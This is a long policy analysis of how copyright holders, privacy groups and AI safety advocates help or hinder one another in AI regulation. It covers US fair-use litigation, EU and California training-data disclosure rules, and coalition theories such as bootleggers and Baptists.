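# How Copyright and Privacy Interests Have Helped and Hindered AI Safety Rules

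## What copyright holders, privacy groups and AI safety advocates want

Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have been writing rules for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and image generators. Publishers, actors, artists and privacy campaigners have fought over those rules for their own reasons. AI safety advocates, a smaller set of organisations, mainly want to prevent severe or catastrophic harm, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its system. The rules that publishers and privacy groups win can make such harm less likely or weaken a safety measure, so either group can help or hinder the safety advocates without intending to.

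### The groups and their demands

Rights holders are the people and companies that own copyright or rights in a person's voice and appearance, or that represent the owners. They include the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for the creative industries, and SAG-AFTRA, the union of US screen actors. Their demands are fairly similar. According to the Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*, the Graphic Artists Guild wants artists to be paid and credited when a developer trains AI on their work, and to control whether the developer may use it at all. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes SAG-AFTRA and the record labels' association, adds that governments should not create new copyright exemptions for AI developers.

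Rights holders also want AI companies to disclose their training material, a demand that the EU has partly met. Without disclosure, a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books will struggle to prove it, because only the company has a full list of what it copied.

Copyright holders can also recruit famous supporters, which few safety organisations can do. In February 2025, more than 1,000 British musicians, including Kate Bush and The Clash, released a silent album to protest against a government proposal that would have let AI companies train on other people's work for free. Ministers backed away from the proposal in March 2026. The Copyright Alliance, which is not a neutral judge, credits the campaigns for this.

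Privacy groups want companies to collect less personal data, delete it sooner, and stop reusing it for purposes that people never agreed to. Noyb, a Vienna organisation founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, files complaints with European regulators. In 2024 it challenged Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, arguing that Meta needed each user's consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington campaigns for data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only what a service needs. Deletion is a particular problem with AI, because removing one person's details from a trained model is much harder than removing them from a database.

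Safety advocates include the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, the Center for AI Safety, and Encode, which began as a student campaign. They want models tested for dangerous abilities before release, serious incidents reported to government, and companies' accounts of their own safety checked by outside auditors. They also want developers to be liable for severe harm, partly to compensate victims and partly to give companies a financial reason to be careful.

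Most of the harms that AI safety advocates fear have not happened yet, whereas an author can sue over a copy that already exists. Because a lawsuit after a catastrophe would be a poor remedy, safety advocates rely much more than the other groups on duties that apply before harm occurs.

### How training copies text and pictures

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, developers first download an enormous amount of text from web pages and books, then filter, clean and store it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, citing the U.S. Copyright Office's report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), notes that this stage alone can produce several copies of one work. Developers then copy the collection to fast storage and show it to the model in batches. Each batch is a further, temporary copy, according to a summary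 of the same report by the law firm Jones Day (2025).

During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. It repeats this a huge number of times. A common method for training image generators is to add random noise to a captioned picture and have the model learn to remove it. PPC Land reports that, according to the Copyright Office, the performance of today's models depends on internet-scale data that includes large amounts of entire works.

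Suppose a nurse writes a blog post about her depression. She owns the copyright in the post, and the post is also personal data about her health. When a developer's crawler (a program that visits and saves web pages) stores it, the developer has copied a protected work and, under European law, has processed personal data. Now suppose a newspaper interviews the nurse instead. The newspaper owns the copyright in the article, but the nurse keeps her data protection rights. Paying the newspaper for a licence can settle the copyright question, but it doesn't affect those rights. Removing names would mostly address the privacy question, but the developer would still have copied a protected work.

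Safety advocates care about what the finished model can do. They mostly don't object to copying works for training, and they worry about training data chiefly when a model could learn something dangerous from it, such as how to make a virus spread more easily.

### The law on that copying

In the United States, the copyright question depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission or payment. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, described both sides' arguments in a lecture printed in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). Rights holders argue that developers copy entire creative works for profit and sell a product that competes with them. Developers reply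 that they use the works as data, for a purpose very different from the author's, and that a licensing market on this scale is impossible.

Under the market factor, an owner who claims harm because nobody paid for a licence assumes that somebody owed the fee, which is the question in dispute. Judges have noticed this circularity. The Copyright Alliance (2026) tries to avoid it in a brief to a New York court by arguing that robust markets for AI training licences already exist.

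Judges have not settled the matter. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training on books was highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. But William Alsup refused to excuse the AI company Anthropic for downloading seven million pirated books. Vince Chhabria sided with Meta but thought that authors could win a later case if they had evidence of "market dilution", in which large numbers of AI-written books undercut human ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, rejects that theory because it would give copyright owners power over new works that do not infringe (EFF, 2026).

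In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the ruling as the first of its kind from a US appeals court. The ruling is less relevant to chatbots than this suggests, because Ross built a direct competitor and its tool did not generate new text. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

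A larger test is pending in New York, where authors and newspapers are suing Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. As of mid-November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use. His decision will be the first anywhere on news publishers' claims (Sag, *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*). The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI and called AI training a matter of national security (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*).

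The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations may copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rights holders cannot forbid it. Anyone else may also copy works for mining, commercially or not, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online works, opting out requires a machine-readable notice. Some rights holders dispute that lawmakers had generative AI in mind when they wrote these exceptions.

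Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, developers must have one of six legal bases before they process personal data, including data from public web pages. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interests. Developers prefer this basis because they cannot ask permission from everyone whose name appears on the web.

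The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, left that route open in a 2024 opinion. The EDPB (2024) wrote that no legal basis ranks above another and that the company must identify the right one. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues report in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical answers. Regulators have thus declined to adopt Noyb's insistence on consent as a general rule.

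Copyright and data protection concerns also overlap in the finished model, because models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. Jones Day reports that, in the Copyright Office's view, weights that hold memorised text could themselves count as infringing copies. European regulators treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, by direct extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. The law firm A&O Shearman calls this a high bar. Finding out what a model will reveal requires testing it, and a tester who tries to get a private phone number out of a chatbot works in much the same way as one trying to get a chapter of a novel or the recipe for a toxin.

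### Splits inside the groups

Privacy defenders do not always side with authors against AI companies. In the New York case, the court had received 52 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people outside the lawsuit, by the deadline of 30 October 2026. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, counted 26 for the authors and newspapers, 18 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight neutral. EFF, which has fought government and corporate surveillance for decades, filed on OpenAI's side, as did Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

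EFF's lawyers say they are defending the public. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) argue that a narrower fair use doctrine would hurt researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, among others. In a fuller statement, EFF argues that a duty to license training data would price out academic researchers and small firms, leaving the field to companies that own large archives or can afford to license them. EFF adds that the licensing fees would rarely reach working artists, because record labels and publishers often fail to pass such payments on. It would prefer strong privacy law, worker protections and antitrust enforcement.

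The point about money also has support outside the digital rights movement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, observes that if the New York Times won its suit, it could sell its articles for training without changing its contracts with its writers. The argument is weaker for novelists who kept their copyrights, but even they would need somebody to build a payment system. Samuelson doubts that anyone can do so cheaply, since ownership records are poor and sending fifty cents to each of millions of people is expensive.

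EFF's position is also in tension with noyb's. EFF says people should not need permission to read a webpage, even if they use software to do it. Under the GDPR, however, using software to save a page about a named person requires a legal basis, and noyb wants that basis to be consent. Both organisations defend privacy, but only noyb would welcome a rule that required permission before training. EFF also counts state AI laws among the tools that rights holders now use to control fair uses, so a safety bill that included copyright duties could lose EFF's support.

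Writers also disagree among themselves. The Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, while the Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to books and research, filed a brief supporting the company. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), the Authors Alliance calls the appeals ruling in that case a disservice to fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the foundation told the court that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

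Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, and Communia, a European association that defends the public domain, take a different middle position. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) called for more openness about all training data, including material outside copyright. A list of copyrighted works alone would be of little use to a privacy regulator or a safety researcher. But the two groups also wanted to keep the existing copyright exceptions for text and data mining, and they opposed requiring developers to list every item. A general summary would give a novelist little proof that a model was trained on her books. The groups also asked for lighter duties on small developers and open-source models. Many safety advocates would oppose that for powerful models, since a developer cannot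 take back published weights.

Safety advocates also disagree among themselves about how much testing can achieve. PauseAI, a protest movement, wants an international halt to development of the most powerful systems, while others would let it continue subject to audits and liability.

The table gives each group's usual position. EFF, for example, shares the privacy groups' position on data retention and disagrees with copyright holders on almost everything.

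| | Rights holders | Privacy groups | Safety advocates | Agreement or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Which works the developer copied | Which personal data it used, and why | Test results, serious incidents, dangerous abilities | Agree on openness, differ on what to publish |
| **Audits** | Checks for copying and ignored opt-outs | Checks for unlawful use and leaks of personal data | Checks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Compatible, though an audit for one purpose may miss the others |
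| **Data retention** | Keep training records as evidence | Delete personal data early | Keep usage records to trace misuse and incidents | Conflict: privacy groups against the other two |
| **Liability** | Damages for copied works | Fines and compensation for unlawful processing | Liability for severe harm | Agree that developers should pay, differ on what for |

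## What makes a group an ally or a rival

Whether a group is an ally or a rival depends on how its campaign affects a particular rule, so compatible demands alone do not make two groups allies. The same group can help with one rule and hinder another.

A *safety side effect* is a rise or fall in the risk of severe AI harm caused by a rule or lawsuit whose promoters had a different goal. An *accidental ally* is a group that lowers this risk unintentionally. A *deliberate ally* has another main purpose but backs a safety measure to prevent severe harm, like the Hollywood performers who signed a letter supporting a California safety bill. A *rival* is a group whose demand makes a safety measure weaker, later or less likely. Many rivals don't oppose safety and have never thought about it.

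To tell whether a group is an ally or a rival, it helps to ask what the group was trying to achieve, what the rule would have been without it, and whether it would stay involved if it got what it wanted.

### What the group wanted and what it changed

A group's published demands are usually the best evidence of its aim. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) describes two creators' coalitions, a British one of more than 40 organisations that began campaigning in December 2024 and an American one that started a year later. It sums up what creators want as transparency, consent and compensation. None of these aims concerns biological weapons or loss of control over AI, so if the two coalitions make such harms less likely, they are accidental allies.

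A group can have mixed motives. An actors' union, for example, may fear for both its members' jobs and public safety. One way to check for the safety motive is to see whether the union supports a measure that doesn't specifically benefit actors, such as a requirement to report that a model has helped a tester design a toxin.

The question about the rule is harder to answer because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a draft bill already requires developers to report serious incidents. Publishers join the campaign and persuade legislators to add a duty to list training works, and the bill passes. If it would have passed anyway, the publishers had no effect on the reporting requirement. If their lobbying supplied the last few votes, they were accidental allies. If the added duty had instead turned enough legislators against the bill to defeat it, the same demand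 would have made the publishers rivals.

Researchers can compare drafts from before and after a group got involved, or look at the reasons legislators gave. Neither method is conclusive. For example, the British ministers who retreated on copyright may have had reasons besides the musicians' protest.

Even a real change to a rule may leave the risk unchanged, and nobody can directly measure its effect on harms that have not happened. A practical substitute is to ask whether the rule helps anyone discover a dangerous ability sooner or gives anyone the power to delay a release. This standard is weaker than a measured fall in risk, but it is probably the best available.

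### A developer that pays for everything

To see whether a group would stay an ally, suppose a developer licenses every book, song and picture in its training set, deletes all the personal data, and trains a new model from scratch. The new model is just as good as the old one at helping a novice make a virus more contagious.

Most publishers would have no complaint. If their fees rise with the developer's sales, they would even want the model to do well. Noyb would lose its objection to training without consent. Privacy groups could still complain about what the developer does with users' conversations, because it changed only the training set. Safety advocates would object as much as before.

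Individual creators would be divided. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that record labels are negotiating deals that could affect all their signed artists, and that artists fear having no say and getting little of the money. An illustrator who receives a fair fee may still lose commissions to the model she helped train. She would still object to what the model can do, but a rule that protected her job would not necessarily stop anyone from using it to make a virus.

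An alliance over training data is therefore likely to end once developers pay for the data or delete it, which they can do long before they know how to make a model safe. In practice, a publisher with a licence still has a reason to lobby for strong copyright, but no comparable reason to lobby for safety tests involving viruses, because licences expire and are worth more when the law requires them.

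Licensing information to AI developers could also make dangers in their systems harder to find. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that outsiders who test very powerful AI systems need private information that the systems have not had access to. If a developer had licensed everything, the testers would have very little such information left. The paper proposes that information producers, in fields such as medicine and journalism, bargain collectively with AI companies, and that safety advocates support them with money and advocacy. This would be a deliberate alliance, but the producers might still leave it once they got a good price.

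### How groups become rivals

A group can become a rival through conflict over substance, competition for legislative time, or a separate settlement.

When two groups conflict over substance, lawmakers cannot grant both demands in full. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the steps of a dangerous experiment, one harmless-looking question at a time, over six months. An investigator can see the pattern only if the company has kept its logs. If a privacy group wins a rule to delete logs after 30 days, the rule protects millions of ordinary users but also erases the evidence. One compromise is to keep only suspicious conversations for longer, but software would then have to scan everyone's conversations to find them, which privacy groups would also dislike.

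Even groups that agree about everything can become rivals when they compete for legislative time. *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier, 1991) summarises the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that major reforms need a "window of opportunity", when people recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal, and politicians find it advantageous to act, all at the same time. If a committee uses that moment to pass a bill on fake recordings of singers, a safety bill may have to wait for years. This kind of rivalry is hard to prove, because the committee might have ignored the safety bill anyway.

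A separate settlement is a deal in which one member of a coalition gets its own demand and stops supporting the rest. The major record labels seem open to one. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music Group, complained in May 2026 that "AI resistance" was setting the music business back, and called AI "an incredible value creation opportunity". *Dream machine* describes the labels' position as accepting that AI continues, provided the platforms pay. Kyncl was talking about music, not safety law, but a label that takes this view has little reason to help delay a model's release.

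*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses a mathematical model to explain why such coalitions break up. One movement wants to restrict AI to uses that assist people instead of replacing them, the other wants unchecked deployment, and the two fight a series of battles. A movement with more parts can survive more defeats, but each part is weaker and so loses more often. Against a strong enough opponent, the weakness matters more, so a completely united movement has the best chance of winning. In the simplest version of the model, a united movement wins about 60% of the time against an opponent that is four times as strong and has ten parts. A movement in two parts wins 39% of the time, and one in four parts less than 1%.

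Unity also has a price. In the model, a member prefers to unite if

(q_united − q_split) × B > c

where the two q's are the chances of winning, B is what victory is worth to the member over time, and c is the cost of joining. Suppose victory is worth $100 million to a record label and joining costs $10 million. Unity raises the chance of winning from 39% to 60%, so joining is worth about $21 million and the label joins. Now an AI company offers a licence that gives the label $60 million of the same benefit whoever wins. Only $40 million still depends on victory, joining is worth about $8.5 million, and the label leaves. The company has paid one member and weakened all of them. B can even be negative in the model, which would describe a label that earns so much from AI music that it would lose money if its old allies won.

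These figures illustrate the logic and are not forecasts. Park and Tegmark also assume that a movement has the same total strength however it is divided. That is doubtful here, because a coalition that adds copyright duties to a safety bill gains publishers but may lose EFF.

### Yandle: bootleggers and Baptists

Economists and political scientists studied coalitions of this sort long before chatbots existed. The best-known account is Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, took the title from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more liquor when legal sellers were closed.

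In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, written 16 years later, Yandle argued that durable social regulation needs both Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on getting the law passed. Bootleggers also care about the details of the law. They want less competition, not less alcohol, so they would never support a ban on Sunday drinking, although Baptists might.

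The details of a rule can defeat its purpose. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required all new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, even if they burned cleaner coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states and most environmental groups were delighted. Miners of cleaner western coal lost out and, in Yandle's view, air quality sometimes suffered.

In AI policy, safety advocates would be the Baptists and publishers the bootleggers. Publishers would probably support "transparency" in general, then fight for wording that covers newspaper articles, whether or not it covers test results. Some rich developers would probably also welcome expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford.

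Publishers differ from bootleggers in one important way. A bootlegger needs the bars to stay closed every Sunday, so he supports the law for as long as he is in business, whereas a publisher can sign a contract with OpenAI and stop campaigning. Publishers also don't need safety advocates to make them look respectable, since Kate Bush probably has more moral appeal to the British public than any AI safety organisation. Noyb is even harder to place. It has no profits to protect, so it would have to count as a second group of Baptists with a different moral cause.

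Yandle's account suggests that a short alliance can be worthwhile because the resulting law may outlast it. He thought that regulations produced by hard-won political bargains were difficult to undo. But timing matters. Drawing on experience under several administrations, a later regulatory economist concluded in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

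### Sabatier: coalitions of belief

Paul Sabatier, a political scientist, thought that shared beliefs hold coalitions together. In his advocacy coalition framework, a coalition consists of officials, interest groups, researchers and others who agree on basic goals and on how the world works, and who try to steer government institutions over many years. Sabatier separates core beliefs, such as how far government should intervene in markets, from secondary ones, such as a preference for a particular policy tool. He assumes that core beliefs, and therefore coalition membership, change little over a decade or more. On this view, EFF and the copyright lobby should remain opponents, and a pact between EFF and the record labels should be short-lived.

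The evidence for this is mixed. *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process* (Zafonte and Sabatier, 2004) analysed 26 years of organisations' testimony about car pollution. The coalitions stayed fairly stable through the 1973–74 oil embargo and the 1980 elections, but the study found little support for the idea that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones.

AI law is also much younger than car pollution law was. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed organisations working on three new issues in Switzerland: fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance. Organisations with the same priorities often wanted different policies, and organisations often worked with others that disagreed with them. In the fracking survey, supporters of restrictions reported 30% of the possible working links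 among themselves and 36% of those with opponents of a ban. Only 22 organisations answered, so a few replies could change these figures, but the other two surveys also found a good deal of cooperation between organisations that disagreed.

Ingold and colleagues add that when an established policy field absorbs a new issue, the old coalitions are likely to carry over. When the issue creates its own field, researchers expect "coalitions of convenience". Copyright lobbyists and digital rights groups opposed each other long before ChatGPT, so Sabatier's framework suits their fight over training data quite well. AI safety has few such camps, so temporary partnerships over a single clause seem more likely there. Sabatier acknowledged that applications of the framework had raised questions about its neglect of interests. This gap is serious because a licensing payment can change a record label's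 position even if everyone's beliefs stay the same.

### Critch: alliances built on an ambiguous word

Some alliances depend on a misunderstanding, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch calls these "conflationary alliances" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018, Critch asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness". He remembers about 30 of the conversations and lists 17 answers, including being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and knowing where one's limbs are. Almost everyone considered what they had described valuable, and more than 80% seemed surprised by other people's answers.

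Critch argues that the more meanings a word has, the more people can unite behind it. A precise definition would break the alliance into factions, so its members tend to resist one, deliberately or out of habit. The work is weak as a study of consciousness because Critch worked from memory and pushed people to avoid near-synonyms such as "awareness", which may have made their answers differ more. One reviewer called the method misleading but still thought the idea of such alliances valuable.

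Critch suggests that "safety" may be another such word, and "transparency" looks like one too. A novelist, a privacy regulator and a virologist could all sign an open letter calling for transparency in AI, but disagree about what a law should make developers publish. The novelist wants titles, the regulator wants sources of personal data, and the virologist wants test results. If Critch is right, their alliance weakens when they move from signing the letter to drafting the law. Leaving the word vague would only postpone the problem, because a regulator or a court would eventually have to choose a meaning.

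Critch's account fits professional lobbyists less well, since they usually know that their partners want something else. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that AI policy groups cooperate openly through "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. In one of its examples, some supporters of norms for publishing AI research might worry about criminals and misinformation, and others about the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open. Such partners can agree on an exact definition if it covers what each of them needs.

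## Disclosure of training data in the EU and California

The EU and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on. Copyright holders have campaigned hard for this kind of disclosure, and their efforts could in principle help safety researchers too. So far, however, safety researchers have learned very little from the summaries.

### From copyrighted works to all training content

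The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not cover copyright. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament added a copyright amendment, which was reportedly a late addition, according to The Verge. The amendment required developers of generative AI to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law", according to Freshfields' *Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023). Parliament kept this requirement in the negotiating position it adopted in June.

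Much of the pressure for disclosure seems to have come from the creative industries. They complained that the 2019 copyright directive left it unclear how to opt out of data mining, and that a developer could get around an opt-out by taking the same work from another database. A public account of copyrighted training data would have helped them find out which developers had used their work despite an opt-out.

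The amendment was hard to put into practice. The EU has no copyright register, so a developer would have had to work out which of billions of web pages were under copyright before it could summarise them. Creative Commons' *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* calls the duty unclear and impractical. Creative Commons and Communia, which had already asked for more openness about all training data, wanted lawmakers to stop limiting the duty to copyrighted works.

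Neither group was campaigning about dangerous models, but the restriction also mattered for safety. A summary limited to copyrighted works could have left out the genetic sequences of viruses, which are facts rather than creative works, or a chemistry manual old enough to be in the public domain.

Spain, which chaired the member states' side of the negotiations in late 2023, removed the restriction. It also proposed that developers publish their copyright policies and show they respect opt-outs. Communia welcomed both changes but still thought the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" was too vague. It wanted developers to list the websites they had copied from and the opt-out signals they had obeyed.

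The final deal, in December 2023, put two duties into what is now Article 53. Under paragraph 1(c), developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Under paragraph 1(d), they must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of "the content used for training", whether or not it is under copyright. Communia wrote that lawmakers had listened to its calls for this second duty to be worded broadly. The wording did change in the direction it had asked for, though lobbyists tend to overstate their influence.

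The EU law also accommodates developers' concerns. A recital, a passage that guides the interpretation of an EU law, states that the summary should be comprehensive in scope "instead of technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. Open Future, a European think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, thought the result reasonable. Its *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023) observes that the recital largely answered the complaint that the duty would take too much effort.

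The EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, including details of their training data, and it would probably have done so even if the creative industries had not campaigned on copyright. Their campaign added a requirement to publish a summary of that data. This requirement also covers some models that the documentation duty does not, because most open-source developers are exempt from the technical documentation but must still publish a summary.

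### The official form and OpenAI's answers

In July 2025 the Commission published the form that developers must fill in, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. Open Future had proposed a more demanding version that asked for the exact size and composition of each dataset. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future reports that the Commission adopted the proposed categories of data but replaced the exact figures with broad ranges.

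The form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has three parts: general information, data sources and data processing. The table lists the form's main fields alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI dated the summary 2 September, a day before it released the model in the EU.

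| Field | What the developer must state | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Name, EU release date, any earlier model it modified | Released 3 September 2026; not a modification of an earlier model |
| **Size and type** | One of three size bands for each of text, images, audio and video; languages; date of the newest data | Top band for all four; many languages; newest data from August 2026 |
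| **Public datasets** | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest | Names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without a link |
| **Private datasets** | Whether the developer bought licences, and for what kind of content; names of other private datasets only if publicly known | Ticks "Other" on licences, a box that the official form lacks; names no datasets |
| **Crawled websites** | Crawler names, behaviour and dates; the top 10% of website domains by amount of content | Names its crawler, GPTBot; gives categories such as patent and research repositories |
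| **User data** | Whether it trained on users' conversations or data from its other services | No for conversations with this model; yes for products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| **Synthetic data** | Names of the AI models that generated it, if they are on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed specialised models |
| **Other sources** | A description of anything else, such as human-written examples | Work by the company, its vendors and hired professionals |
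| **Processing** | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Obeys websites' instructions to crawlers; removal steps "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

Even a developer that completed the form in full would reveal little about quantities. The top band for text is over 10 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 11 trillion looks the same as one trained on 100 trillion. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of its type. Developers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

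The list of websites is the most useful item for a publisher, and OpenAI did not provide one. A newspaper editor cannot tell from the phrase "community and general-interest sites" whether the company copied her paper. The Commission's drafting may be partly to blame, because its notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", while the disclosure form calls for a list of domains and suggests a downloadable file. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about this field.

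OpenAI also says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Presumably someone else collected the oldest pages, in which case those pages may belong under public datasets.

OpenAI writes several times that it filtered the data for "quality and safety", but it does not say what it removed. As Critch would expect, "safety" is ambiguous here. It could mean removing child abuse images, malware or instructions for growing a virus, and a biosecurity researcher would need to know which.

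### Late summaries and first enforcement

The disclosure duty took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which enforces it, could not impose fines until a year later, and most large developers waited to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints in full the company's one-sentence description of GPT-5's training data.

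In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for completed forms and found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) grades the five documents they did find against 242 criteria. Apertus, a Swiss public project, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, earned a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by writing that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

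The prospect of fines changed developers' behaviour. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.5 summary 29 July 2026 and its GPT-5.2 summary 30 July, just before enforcement began. In the first week of August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not say which version of Common Crawl they had used, although the archive changes with every new collection.

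By December the lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one. In its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grades of C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. The newest summary from Pleias, a small French company, has an A+ for both. The grades measure how well developers followed the form, so an A+ does not mean that a summary gives safety researchers what they need.

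The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. They wrote to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Separately, they asked some makers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, what access they gave outside testers, and how they monitored use after release.

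A company that breaks the summary rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the procedure for imposing these fines was still in draft in October 2026. According to the lab's tracker, the investigation of the summaries is still under way. Officials will check whether a developer filled in the form properly, but not whether it used a particular book.

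There is little sign so far that copyright and safety enforcement are competing for the same officials' time, though they could. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, three months after the large round of copyright letters.

### California's law and the fight over it

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when developers collected it, how they cleaned it, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The question about personal information is more direct than anything in the EU form. But California does not require a list of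 websites or prescribe a form, so companies' summaries are harder to compare.

The first disclosures were about as vague as the law allowed. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI said only that its datasets included "data that may be protected by copyright" and data in the public domain.

Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that California had created a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. As the law firm Jones Walker points out, he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not whether the law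 is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was still pending in late October.

The appeal has brought safety and privacy groups together. In July 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit working on the safety of new technologies, filed a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with 28 scholars and civil society groups to defend the law. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, promotes the same brief on its page *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

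LASST's lawyers compare the summary to an ingredient label. In their introduction, they mention unpaid artists, users worried about personal information, and parents worried about child abuse images in training data. They do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

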